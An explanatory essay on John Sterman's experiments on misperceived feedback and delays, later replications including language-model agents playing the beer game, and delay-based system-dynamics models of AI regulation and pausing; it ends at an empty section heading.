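# Sterman's misperceptions of feedback and the governance of fast-moving AI

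## The 1989 experiments on delays and feedback

People misperceive feedback when they misjudge how long an action takes to have its effect, or fail to see that their own earlier actions partly caused the conditions they are reacting to. The term comes from John Sterman of the MIT Sloan School of Management, who works in system dynamics, the modelling of firms, economies and other systems as quantities that build up and drain away, usually by computer simulation. In 1989 he published two experiments on such errors. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* reports one in which people, each working alone, managed investment for a simulated economy. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* reports the other, in which teams of four ran a simulated chain of beer suppliers. People did very badly in both, and in much the same way. The finding is relevant to AI governance because the actions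 of those who oversee AI also take time to have an effect, and the industry responds to what they do.

### The diner and the ordering rule

In both experiments, a manager tries to keep a quantity near a target but can control only how fast more is added. The quantity, such as the cases of beer in a warehouse or the factories in an economy, is a stock. The amount that enters or leaves it per week or per year is a flow. If a low stock leads the manager to order more, and the orders refill the stock, the chain of causes returns to its start and forms a feedback loop. It is a balancing loop because it counteracts the change that set it off.

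Hammering in a nail is easy. You look at the nail, hit it if it still sticks out, and look again. The working-paper version of *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) applies the same routine to a restaurant. The desired stock is a full stomach and the actual stock is an empty one. Each time the waiter passes, the diner notices that he is still hungry and orders dinner. He stops only when the first plate arrives, and by then the kitchen is preparing a series of dinners he doesn't need.

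Unlike the nail example, the restaurant example involves a delay, the time between an action and its effect. There can also be a delay between a change and somebody noticing it. Any delay creates a supply line, which is everything that someone has ordered or started but that has not yet arrived or taken effect. Although nobody really behaves like the diner in the restaurant, many people have burned a meal on an electric range because the coil kept heating the pan after they switched it off. The heat left in the coil is also a supply line.

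Sterman wrote down a rule for how much a person orders in each period:

orders = max(0, Lᵉ + α(S* − S) + αβ(SL* − SL))

Lᵉ is expected losses, the amount the person expects to leave the stock during the period through sales or wear. S is the actual stock and S* is the desired stock. SL is the actual supply line and SL* is the desired supply line, which depends on the delay. For example, a shop that wants 1,000 items a week from a supplier six weeks away always needs 6,000 on order. The stock adjustment, α, is the fraction of the gap between desired and actual stock that the person tries to close each period. The supply-line weight, β, is the fraction of the supply line the person takes into account. The "max(0, …)" only rules out negative orders.

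Most of what follows depends on β. A person with β = 1 gives a case on order the same weight as a case in the warehouse, while a person with β = 0 forgets each order as soon as they place it, like the diner.

The rule follows what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a readily available number (here, the loss they expect) and correct it for whatever else seems to matter. Sterman fitted the formula to people's actual orders, without assuming that anyone works through it, and used the fitted values of α and β to measure what each person was responding to.

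### One investor with full information

The investment experiment is the cleaner of the two because it leaves participants few excuses for poor decisions. Forty-nine people took part: MIT students of management and engineering, scientists and economists from the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union, and executives with experience of investment decisions, including several company presidents. Each ran the part of a simulated economy that makes capital goods, the plant and machines used to make other things. Each period, they decided only how much new capital to order for the sector's own use. A period represented two years, a trial lasted 36 periods, and decisions had no time limit. The screen displayed every variable in the model, including the supply line.

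Subjects knew everything except the consumer-goods sector's future orders, which followed an almost trivial pattern. The orders stood at 450 units a period, rose without warning to 500 in the third period, and stayed there.

A subject's score was the average gap between the production that customers wanted and the capacity to produce it, so lower was better and a surplus counted as heavily as a shortage. Total demand rose by about a tenth in a single step. The best possible score was 19, with the system back in balance five periods after the step. The mean score was 591. One subject scored 8,229, with capacity above 27,000 units, but without that trial the mean was still 432, and the best individual score, 78, was four times the optimum. Capacity peaked at 2,232 units on average, or 1,703 without the outlier, against 630 in the optimal run. Four of the 49 subjects got the system back to equilibrium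 before the trial ended.

The task is difficult because it contains a reinforcing loop, which amplifies changes. The sector builds its own machines, so an order for new capacity adds to the demand it is meant to meet. In a trial that Sterman presents as typical, the subject responded to the step in demand by ordering 150 units, when 50 would have replaced normal wear. Those orders added to the backlog and raised desired production, so the subject ordered more, reaching 500 units a period by year 10. Desired production peaked at 1,590 in year 12. Then capacity caught up, the backlog cleared, and demand collapsed, because much of it had been the subject's own orders. Earlier orders kept arriving and took capacity past 1,600. The subject cut orders to zero, waited 24 years while capacity wore out, let it fall too far, and started a second cycle.

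That second cycle is perhaps the oddest result in the data, since by then the subjects had seen outside demand stay at 500 for decades of simulated time. In one trial, capacity had fallen to 570 and was about to fall by roughly another 60, so the subject sensibly ordered 60 to replace the loss. That would have been enough if total demand had stayed at 500, but the order itself added to demand. Total demand rose to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, and the subject was short again.

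Sterman distinguished two errors. Subjects misjudged the delay, pushing too hard to close the gap and giving too little weight to orders already on their way. They also treated demand as external, although their own orders were feeding it. The ordering rule accounted for 85% of the variance in the pooled orders. For this experiment he estimated the coefficient on the supply line as a single number (αβ in the formula above), and in 27 of the 49 trials it was either zero or not statistically significant. He concluded that most subjects had ignored the supply line altogether, which is somewhat stronger than the statistics allow. A coefficient estimated from 36 decisions can be statistically insignificant without being zero, and the average was 0.40, compared with 0.55 for the stock adjustment.

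To find out whether the rule was at fault, he put those two averages into the model in place of a human subject. The simulated investor produced the same boom and bust that people had. He then cut the link from capital orders to demand, so that demand came only from outside and the delivery delay stayed constant, and ran the rule again with the same two numbers. Capacity moved quickly to its new level and settled without oscillating. So the rule is reasonable for a small firm whose orders are too few to move its market, but it fails when the same person's orders make up much of the market. The rule doesn't account for this difference, and the subjects apparently gave it little thought.

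An average rule may not describe any individual subject, but Sterman (1988), in *Deterministic Chaos in an Experimental Economic System*, also simulated each subject's own estimates. About 40% of them produced instability that never died out, including some cases of mathematical chaos. The majority were stable, so most subjects were following rules that would eventually have brought the economy to rest, though very slowly and at great expense. One weakness of the design, which Sterman acknowledged, is that subjects received no money for doing well.

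### The beer game

The beer game has little in common with the investment task except the delay. It's a board game that MIT had used for decades to teach management students. Four players form a chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week customers order beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Orders take time to travel up the chain, and beer takes time to travel down. Each case in stock costs its holder 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it. Players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

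Every stage begins with 12 cases in stock and four cases a week moving through the chain. In week 5, customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there. Players expect the game to last 50 weeks, but the organisers stop it after about 36 so that nobody runs down their stock in anticipation of the end.

Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players over four years and kept 11 games, with 44 players. Players recorded their own games by hand, and he discarded every game whose records were off by more than a few cases for more than a few weeks. The games with the widest swings tended to have slightly more of these errors, so this selection probably favoured the better players and made the results look milder.

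The average team ran up costs of $2,028, about ten times Sterman's benchmark of $204. The benchmark is the lowest cost the ordering rule could achieve using only the information each player had, so the true optimum may be lower still. But it is also rather demanding, because Sterman found the rule's settings by testing values against this game's demand pattern and gave all four stages the same good settings. A real player had no such foreknowledge and had three erratic colleagues. The tenfold gap therefore doesn't measure how much a sensible individual could have saved.

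Stocks ran down along the chain, players built up backlogs and ordered heavily, and then the beer arrived all at once. Peak orders averaged 15 cases a week at the retailer, 19 at the wholesaler, 27 at the distributor and 32 at the factory, although customer demand never exceeded eight. This increase in order swings as orders move up a supply chain is called the bullwhip effect.

Some amplification is unavoidable when production takes time. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) shows this with a simulated manufacturer that takes full account of its supply line. When sales jump by 20%, inventory falls before new production can arrive, and the manufacturer has to produce more than it sells for a while to rebuild it. New production peaks more than 42% above its old level, and then the system settles. Sterman attributes the amplification and lateness to the physical delay, and the repeated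 overshooting to people who keep correcting after they have already corrected enough.

The fitted rule explained 71% of the variance in players' orders. The best settings were α = 1, which means closing the whole gap every week, and β = 1, which means counting everything on order. The players' mean β was 0.34. These figures come from the 1987 working paper. Sterman's 2015 chapter, which restates the published article, gives the same percentage and mean β. It also agrees that there were 44 players and that their costs were about ten times the benchmark, though it calls the benchmark "optimal", which is a less careful term. The chapter puts the bullwhip at a factor of four and the working paper at seven, but they use the same data. The chapter divides the factory's peak of 32 by customer demand of 8, while the working paper divides the factory's rise of 28 by the customers' rise of 4.

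The factory manager on a team called Grizzly shows the mechanism at full strength, with α = 0.65 and β = 0. Beer takes three weeks to brew, so this player saw no improvement after ordering about two-thirds of the shortfall, and ordered the same amount again in each of the next two weeks. By the time the first batch arrived, the orders totaled 1.95 times the shortfall. The table shows these orders for a steady shortfall of 100 cases, excluding orders that replace sales, along with what the same player would have ordered with a higher β.

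| Supply-line weight (α = 0.65) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Ordered before the first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (Grizzly) | 65 | 65 | 65 | 195 |
| β = 0.34 (the players' mean) | 65 | 51 | 39 | 155 |
| β = 1 | 65 | 23 | 8 | 96 |

In the actual game, the distributor's orders to Grizzly's factory rose from 4 cases a week to 20, and the factory raised its own from 4 to 50. The factory's stock later reached 69 cases, just as the distributor, who had also ordered too much, cut back to about five cases a week. The factory manager on another team, Suds, faced a larger increase, with the distributor's orders rising to 50. This manager had α = 0.35 and β = 1.05, which amounts to fully accounting for beer already on order, and began cutting orders before the backlog peaked because enough beer was on the way. The Suds factory's orders varied less than the orders it received.

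Grizzly was an extreme case. Sterman's estimates of β range from 0 to 1.05. Nine players had an estimate of exactly zero, while five took account of more than two-thirds of their supply line. For four others β has no value, because their orders did not respond to their stock at all. Most players counted some of their supply line, nearly all counted too little, and a few counted it as they should have, so it is false to say that people in general ignore it.

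Neglect of the supply line was only part of the trouble. Across the investment subjects, excluding the outlier, a stock-adjustment coefficient 0.1 higher went with a score nearly a fifth worse, and a supply-line coefficient 0.1 higher went with a score about a tenth better. Subjects who adjusted their stock more aggressively therefore did worse, regardless of how much they accounted for earlier orders. They ordered too much to begin with and cut back too late.

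The mean α in the beer game was 0.26, which seems cautious compared with the ideal of 1, but an α of 1 is safe only for a player who counts everything on order. Even with the average α and β, a player facing a steady shortfall will have ordered more than the whole shortfall by the fifth week without a delivery. Waits that long happen when the upstream supplier has run out. How fast a person can safely react depends on how well they keep track of the actions they have already started.

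### Whom the players blamed

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew demand rising from four cases to a peak between 12 and 40, then falling to between zero and 12. They thought customers had led them to order more and then cut back. Real demand had risen once and then stayed constant, which shocked many players, and some refused to believe it. Few suggested that their own ordering had caused the swings. Asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of customer demand. These would have been of limited use, because a factory manager who ignores beer already on order (β = 0) would order the same beer three times even with a perfect forecast.

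Sterman took these sketches as evidence that people look outside themselves for the causes of what happens to them. The sketches support that reading, but the players' error was understandable. Orders reaching the factory did surge and collapse, and its manager could not see customer demand or ask about it, so a surge in demand was a fair guess. The team as a whole had produced the swings, and no single player could have prevented all of them. The investment experiment is better evidence that people miss the effects of their own actions, because each subject played alone and could see everything. Those subjects were also surprised when demand fell just as they caught up with it.

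Both experiments differ greatly from a working company, as Sterman acknowledged. Real managers have more time, more data and professional advice, but they also have more decisions to make and worse information than a game board gives. He did not find it credible that a manager would simply forget what the firm had on order. He suggested that in a real market the supply line is spread over many competitors, each of whom knows only its own pending projects. Ten developers can each see that a city is short of offices and each start a building, without any of them losing track of its own projects. He pointed out that some of the least stable markets, such as commercial construction, machine tools, electronic components and farm commodities, combine long delays with poor knowledge of what rivals have under way. This was a hypothesis in 1987, and he said it needed studies of what firms know about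 one another's plans. Publishing the missing information might not cure the problem, since his investment subjects had the whole supply line on the screen and mostly gave it too little weight.

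## Later tests on people and on AI agents

Sterman's investment subjects played once and earned nothing for playing well, so practice or a better incentive might have corrected their error. Since 1989, researchers have tried both, along with clearer instructions, market prices and shared information. Most of these helped somewhat, but none reliably removed the error.

### Practice, prices and shared information

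In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) gave 122 students at MIT's management school five attempts each at managing a new product in a simulated ten-year market. Every quarter, the student set a price and a target for factory capacity. New capacity took a year to arrive on average. Word of mouth from buyers brought in more buyers, and this reinforcing loop made sales climb until nearly everyone who wanted the product had one and only replacement sales remained. The five markets differed in the strength of word of mouth and in how long the product lasted, so some collapsed much harder than others. Students had no time limit, saw full results after every decision, and earned bonus points towards their course grade in proportion to profit.

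One student planned to grow at the market's pace. Orders peaked in quarter 12, but his capacity kept rising until quarter 18, when orders were at their lowest. By quarter 21 he had lost $475 million, and he wrote "fire the CEO" in his log.

Paich and Sterman compared the students' profits with those of a simple rule that projected the latest sales growth forward and set the price at cost plus a fixed margin. The rule did not account for the market filling up, yet it earned more than the student in 492 of 565 markets. Paich and Sterman called the rule naive, which is a little unfair to the students, because the researchers had tuned two of its settings to earn the most across these same five markets.

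The students' average profit rose from 13% of the rule's in the first market to 63% in the fifth, but experience did not narrow the difference between easy and hard markets. With weak word of mouth and frequent replacement, students averaged a profit of $605 million against the rule's $922 million. With strong word of mouth and a long-lasting product, they averaged a loss of $121 million against the rule's profit of $229 million. The students had mostly learned roughly how big the market would end up, and by the fifth attempt they were paying less attention to current demand than in the first. One student went straight to a capacity of about two million units and stayed there until quarter 30, although orders passed five million.

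The design made learning hard because each student played each market only once. It tested whether students could apply what they learned in one market to another with stronger feedback, which is harder than improving at a familiar game.

Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, varied the delay and strength of the feedback in an inventory task. As either increased, people did worse relative to what was possible, and in the hardest versions many would have done better by making no corrections. Kampmann and Sterman (1992), in *Do markets mitigate misperceptions of feedback in dynamic tasks?*, tested flexible prices, the remedy an economist would suggest. In principle, everyone can learn of a glut from a falling price, even people who have lost track of what they ordered. Flexible prices reduced the damage in the experimental markets but did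 not eliminate it.

The subjects of the 1989 investment experiment had the facts on the screen, but perhaps they never understood the game. In *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, a condensed version of a 2002 dissertation, Bois describes rerunning the game with 150 volunteers and testing their knowledge of it. They averaged 55 out of 100 on the test, even after instruction and a practice game. Some volunteers got a fuller tutorial, some got a card with a formula, some got both and some got neither. The formula was to order twice the capital about to wear out, add half of any shortfall in capacity, and subtract everything already on order. Lower scores were better, and the optimum was 19. Anyone who followed the formula exactly would have scored 67, but the typical score among the 138 players Bois analysed was about 550. He saw some of them throw the card away.

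Both aids improved scores on average, but when Bois split the players by motivation, the gain was statistically clear only among those who strongly agreed that they had done their best. He chose this question after his other measures of effort predicted little. The players who strongly agreed also scored ten points higher on the knowledge test, so they may have understood the game better, whether or not they tried harder.

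In the original beer game, players could reasonably blame the bullwhip effect on surprises in customer demand. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, removed that explanation by telling players in advance that weekly demand would be a whole number from zero to eight, each equally likely. The bullwhip effect still appeared, and players still gave too little weight to beer on order. When everyone on a team could also see everyone else's inventory, orders swung less, but the effect remained.

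Sharing probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than that result suggests, and a single team could easily see no benefit. Davis and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 at two American universities, and Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) reprint the figures in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. The median variance of orders fell from 30.9 to 19.8 at Wisconsin–Madison and from 20.5 to 17.6 at Texas–Dallas. If sharing had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time at Madison and 22% at Dallas, compared with 3% in the original experiment.

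### Stock-flow failure

Even without delays, people can misjudge how a stock changes from what flows in and out. The evidence for this simpler error, known as stock-flow failure, comes from later studies. Sterman's 1989 experiments do not show whether people make it, because participants could read their stock off a screen or count it on a board.

*Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2009) used a graph with two lines, one for the people entering a department store each minute and one for the people leaving. Almost anyone can find the minute when the most people entered, but it is harder to find when the store was fullest. Suppose entries peak at 30 a minute and then decline, while a steady 10 people a minute leave. When entries are down to 15, the store is still gaining five people a minute. It is fullest when entries have fallen to 10,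 which is where the lines cross on the graph.

Many highly educated people chose the minute when entries were highest, or when entries exceeded exits by the most. They assumed that a stock rises and falls with its flow. Cronin and colleagues found that neither trouble reading graphs, nor an unfamiliar setting, nor a lack of motivation could explain the mistake.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, found the same error on a question with greater consequences. They told graduate students at MIT that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would rise for a while and then level off, and asked them to sketch the emissions that would produce this. Emissions were about twice what oceans and plants removed, so the concentration could level off only if emissions fell until they equalled removal. Most students drew emissions that stayed above removal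 throughout, which is like expecting the water in a bath to stop rising while the tap still runs faster than the drain. Someone who believes this will also think it safe to wait for clear harm before acting, because they expect the stock to respond as soon as the flow does.

However, people's answers also depend on how the question is presented. Fischer, Degen and Funke (2015), in *Improving Stock-Flow Reasoning With Verbal Formats*, got better answers when they described the flows in words instead of plotting them. Fischer and Gonzalez (2016), in *Making Sense of Dynamic Systems*, gave a standard task to 148 people and found fewer errors when the format drew attention to the system as a whole rather than to single data points. So the failure is partly due to presentation, and at least some of the people who get the graph wrong can reason about accumulation. Neither study asked people to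 manage a system, so it is not known whether they would also have ordered less in Sterman's beer game.

### When practice works

The best evidence that people can learn comes from the beer game itself. Fu and Gonzalez (2006), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, had 20 people at Carnegie Mellon University play 20 games of 52 weeks each, always as the distributor. Demand rose, fell and recovered in the same order every time, but the timing varied slightly so that nobody could memorise it. The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth.

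Half of the players thought aloud during those three games, and their attention shifted to the right things. References to the supply line rose from an average of 2.1 in the first game to 6.6 in the last, and remarks about planning ahead rose from 0.5 to 7. References to their own inventory and backorders fell from 16.9 to 5.3. In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez removed from the screen most of the information a distributor doesn't need, and the average cost of the first game dropped to 218. By the eleventh game this group did no better than the first group had, so the simpler screen mainly helped early on.

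This is strong evidence that people can take account of what they have ordered. But Fu and Gonzalez had also made the game much easier. A computer played the other three positions and passed demand along without amplifying it, as a panicking colleague might have done. The distributor could see what customers were ordering from the retailer, which gave advance warning of changes. The distributor's orders also could not affect demand. The players learned to allow for a delay but had no opportunity to learn that they were causing their own problems, which was the other half of Sterman's finding.

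People learn from feedback when it comes quickly, when it is clear which action caused it, and when the same situation recurs many times. Paich and Sterman's students saw results after every decision, but a low price in one quarter might cause harm two years later. They also made fewer than 200 sets of decisions, in markets whose behaviour changed from one attempt to the next. Fu and Gonzalez's players made 1,040 decisions in a game that hardly changed. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. Knowing that a task is hard is not enough to do it well. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) compared two ways of presenting results, and the reasons participants gave for their decisions showed that they were aware of the complications but could not cope with them in either format.

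### Language models in the beer game

Language models don't get tired or bored, and they can play thousands of games. Their training data also presumably includes descriptions of the beer game. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether the models make the same mistakes as people.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran Croson and Donohue's comparison on 11 older models, none of which was built to reason at length before answering. In their main results, shared inventory information steadied the orders of only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, though their appendix also reports a clear effect for a large Llama model. The other models' failure to match people is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues counted an effect only if it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and none of the three human results for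 this experiment would have met that threshold.

Jiang and colleagues used newer models, including two built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. They ran each setup for 32 games of 20 weeks with the same known demand of zero to eight cases. In every setup, orders grew more variable from the retailer up to the factory, and all the models gave too little weight to beer on order. Sharing inventory information reduced the swings for all four models. The models resemble people in these respects, but their orders were far less erratic than those of the human teams.

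Jiang and colleagues report that the underweighting was statistically significant everywhere, but not how much of the supply line each model counted, so the size of GPT-5's error cannot be compared with that of Sterman's players, for whom he estimated a fraction of 0.34. Reasoning did reduce costs, which averaged 567 for a team of four GPT-5 agents, compared with 642 for GPT-4.1. A single stronger agent placed anywhere above the retailer lowered its own costs but raised those of the chain. An ordinary formula that subtracts deliveries already on the way produced no significant bullwhip in the same game, so the task does not require much intelligence.

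*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive results, with costs up to 80% below those of student teams at Georgia Tech. The three main models were GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen-3 4B. None was among the strongest available when the study appeared in May 2026, and much stronger models have come out since.

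The 80% figure comes from a setup in which every AI agent saw current customer demand and had a budget that limited its orders. Long and colleagues write that the students played under identical conditions, but they describe these two aids only as adjustments to the AI agents, and in their account of the standard game only the retailer sees customer demand. It is therefore fairer to compare the students with agents that had neither aid.

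| Players (20-week game) | Average cost, no aids | Average cost, shared demand and budget |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $652 |

The aids hardly mattered for the best model, because its cost was already 77% below the student average without them. But the student average is a poor benchmark. Long and colleagues dropped one team with a cost above $200,000, and four of the remaining 11 still did so badly that they pulled the mean far above the median of $1,735. Without help, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick did worse than the median team. The best student team, at $695.50, did about as well as the best AI setup. It is also unclear which model won, because the text names Qwen-3 4B while the results table lists Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model that was not built for reasoning.

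Long and colleagues found that sharing information about beer on order with the agents often made the bullwhip worse, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that sharing inventory levels helped every model they tried. The two groups used different models and shared somewhat different data, so it is too early to assume that showing an agent more of the system will steady it.

The agents were also unreliable. Long and colleagues had each model play the same 25-week game 30 times, and the standard deviation of the cost ranged from 26% of the mean for Qwen-3 4B to 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini averaged $3,927 but once spent $8,644. Costs varied even more among the student teams, but those teams were made up of different people, whereas each model played every game with the same instructions. Small differences in early orders changed the stock and the backlog, which changed later orders, so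 the runs differed more with each week and with each step from the retailer up to the factory. This happened even when customers ordered four cases every week.

Long and colleagues took 10 and then 100 answers for each order and used the most common one, which should have removed the variation if it came only from randomness in how a model picks its words. The variation persisted. They concluded that the models lacked a sound way of deciding what to order, and overreacted to backlogs or neglected beer already ordered but not yet delivered. A spending limit cut the average cost of Qwen-3 4B by 22% and the worst-case cost by 45%. But they set the limit at twice total customer demand, which a real manager would have to guess.

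Training worked better. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B on many simulated games, judging each order by all the costs that followed it until the end of the game, which ties each action to its delayed effects. The average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of the worst of 30 runs fell from $2,847 to $1,353. This model learned from the experience of all four positions at once. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each position, using only that position's costs, the chain performed worse than it had without training.

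## Feedback and delay in models of AI governance

Work on AI governance often refers to feedback and delay, but rarely to Sterman's experiments. Five recent works rely on these ideas: a white paper on risk-based regulation, a model of how to pause AI, a study of delayed punishment, an economic model of an international pause, and an essay on complexity theory. Only the white paper cites Sterman, and it cites his 2000 textbook, *Business Dynamics*, not the experiments. Five works are too few to show how the whole field uses his research, but these five make almost no use of the evidence that people misjudge delays, even where the mathematics is close to his.

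Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, cites the textbook for the claim that feedback loops often delay and amplify the harm AI does. He criticizes regulation that sorts AI systems into risk classes, as the European Union's AI Act does. He imagines a regulator that requires bias audits and human oversight for hiring software. Firms respond by splitting one system into several parts, each too minor to fall under the rules. The audits find no problems, but the parts together still discriminate, and the source of the discrimination is harder to find.

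Sterman's experiments support some of Paz's argument. A regulator could misread an industry that its own rules have reshaped, much as Sterman's investors misread the demand they had created. But the investors failed in a system with fixed rules and a best strategy that a computer could find, and nobody in it was trying to evade them. Paz's claim that firms adapt in ways regulators cannot predict may well be true, but it needs evidence from actual regulation. He says the pattern has been observed repeatedly, although his only worked example is invented.

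Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk argue, in a forthcoming chapter listed on MIT Sloan's *John D. Sterman* profile, that AI's emissions are growing now while the savings it makes possible will take time. This delay concerns AI's effect on the climate rather than the oversight of AI systems. The same profile summarises a Boston Globe article on Sterman's doubts that the AI industry can regulate itself, but the article gives an opinion about governance and does not test it.

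### A model for pausing AI

The closest work to Sterman's in method is *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, which WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026. It is a system-dynamics model with three layers. The bottom layer, Reality, contains the technology and the market that drive AI development. Its effects feed into Perception, which covers present harms and the risk of future ones. Perception feeds into Response, where public concern, activism and industry lobbying shape regulation. Regulation then slows development in Reality, which closes the feedback loop.

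Several feedback loops run through these layers. Better AI speeds up AI research and attracts investment, which produces better AI. It also gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced models to study, but they compete with capabilities researchers to use them. Harm from AI leads to public grievance and then to regulation, a balancing loop that activists speed up and vested interests obstruct. As the industry becomes more important to the economy, it spends more on lobbying against a pause, which allows further growth.

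WillPetillo and colleagues also built a much smaller model of how anything can stop a self-reinforcing process. It has a capacity, C, which grows, and a limiter, L, which restrains it. They describe its behaviour in words and graphs, and the simplest equations that reproduce it are:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L)

Here a is the rate at which capacity would grow without restraint, and k is the rate at which the gap between capacity and limiter turns into new restraint. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate a − k. If k is smaller than a, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If k is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off.

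For example, suppose a is 0.5 a year, k is 1 a year, and C starts at 100 with no limiter in place. The gap halves about every 17 months, and C levels off at 200. If k were 0.5 instead, C would rise by 50 every year without end.

WillPetillo and colleagues argue that each step between an advance in AI and a political response delays and weakens that response, so anything that shortens or skips a step is valuable. They think laws that only require transparency may matter more than they seem to, if such laws help governments respond faster to incidents. They consider it even more important to strengthen the response along the way, which could happen if the public reacts more strongly than an incident seems to warrant or if politicians do more than voters demand.

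### What a delay does to the pause model

The two equations let the limiter respond immediately, although the full model is largely about delays. The calculations below add a delay and are not the work of WillPetillo and colleagues. Suppose that the limiter responds to the gap as it was τ years ago:

d(gap)/dt = a × gap(t) − k × gap(t − τ)

A short delay makes C overshoot and then settle. A long one produces swings that grow over time. At the boundary, the gap swings steadily at some frequency ω, which requires a = k cos(ωτ) and ω = k sin(ωτ). Solving for the delay gives:

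τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

With a at 0.5 and k at 1, the limit is about 1.2 years. The table shows what happens when the delay is below or above that limit, assuming regulators start watching at time zero and their first restraints arrive τ years later.

| Delay | First peak of C | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (no overshoot) | Stays level |
| 6 months | Barely above 200 | Settles at 200 |
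| 1 year | 261 | Swings fade and C settles at 200 |
| 18 months | 380 | Swings grow |

The later swings are unrealistic because they require C to fall whenever the limiter exceeds it, and AI capabilities do not readily disappear. WillPetillo and colleagues note that releasing a model openly is hard to reverse. If C could not fall, a one-year delay would leave it at 261 or higher, even though that delay is stable under the formula. The first overshoot therefore matters more than the stability limit.

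Without a delay, as they found, only the ratio of k to a determines whether capacity levels off, and the absolute speed only stretches or compresses the graph. With a delay, speed also affects whether capacity levels off, because doubling both a and k leaves the ratio unchanged but halves the longest workable delay, from 1.2 years to 0.6.

Sterman's ordering rule can be applied to the model by assuming that the delay falls between deciding on a restriction and its taking effect. Restrictions that have been decided on but are not yet in force then form a supply line. A regulator who ignores the supply line (β = 0) behaves as in the equation above. If the regulator instead counts it in full (β = 1), subtracting it from the gap before deciding on more restrictions, the longest workable delay becomes 1/a − 1/k.

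| Strength of response, k (a = 0.5 a year) | Longest workable delay, ignoring restrictions on the way | Longest workable delay, counting them in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 1 | 1.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 2 | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 0.4 years | 1.75 years |

A stronger response shortens the delay a regulator can tolerate if they ignore pending restrictions, but lengthens it if they count them. Likewise, a strong response in the beer game helped only players who counted the orders already on the way. But counting isn't always better here because, unlike beer demand, capacity keeps growing while a restriction is pending. A regulator who counts pending restrictions but doesn't allow for this growth does too little, and if the response is also weak, capacity grows without limit. Neither kind of regulator can cope with a delay of more than two years, the time it takes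 unrestrained capacity to grow 2.7-fold.

A strong public reaction to an incident could help in the way WillPetillo and colleagues hope, but only if the response comes quickly or regulators keep track of what they have already started. Their case for transparency laws is safer, because a shorter delay helps in every row of the table.

### Delayed punishment

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed a similar delay in an institution that punishes risky behaviour. His examples are content moderation and financial supervision, so the model applies to AI by analogy. In the model, a fraction of a population behaves "radically", which benefits them unless the institution punishes it. The institution punishes more as radical behaviour spreads, but it responds to the fraction it observed some time ago.

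Without a delay, the population settles at a stable mix. The mix loses stability when the delay reaches a critical value of π/(2b), where b measures how strongly punishment pulls the population back towards balance. This is the pause model's formula with a = 0, since nothing in Itkin's population grows by itself. A sharper response by the institution raises b and so lowers this critical value. Itkin proves that the swings stay bounded when the delay exceeds it.

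Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network, with 50 runs for each setting. He classed a run as "runaway" if the radical fraction passed 40% at any point in the second half, though its average over that half never exceeded 30%. When agents reacted only to the institution's current alarm level and had no memory, all runs were stable without a delay and 90% were stable with a delay of two steps, but 62% were runaway at three steps and 96% at eight. Agents that learned from past punishment did better under delay, with runaway in 32% of runs at eight steps and 66% at 20, but it also occurred in 10% of their runs without a delay. Runaway never occurred when agents' behaviour ignored the alarm, because that broke the feedback loop.

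A simulation step has no length in calendar time, so the critical delay of two to three steps can't be compared with the 1.2 years above. Both models have a threshold that falls as the response gets stronger. This pattern isn't universal, since Itkin cites earlier work in which a delay leaves the balance stable and says that the effect depends on the model.

Itkin also built into the model the mistake that Sterman found in people. The institution responds to an outdated alarm level by a fixed rule and doesn't allow for how agents will react to punishment it has already triggered. The simulation therefore shows the effects such a mistake would have, but not whether real institutions make it. Replacing the fixed rule with a regulator that learned by trial and error, but still received the same outdated information, cut runaway from 32% to 20% of runs at a delay of six steps, too small a difference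 to rule out chance. The share of stable runs rose only slightly, from 36% to 40%.

### An agreement with a shrinking response time

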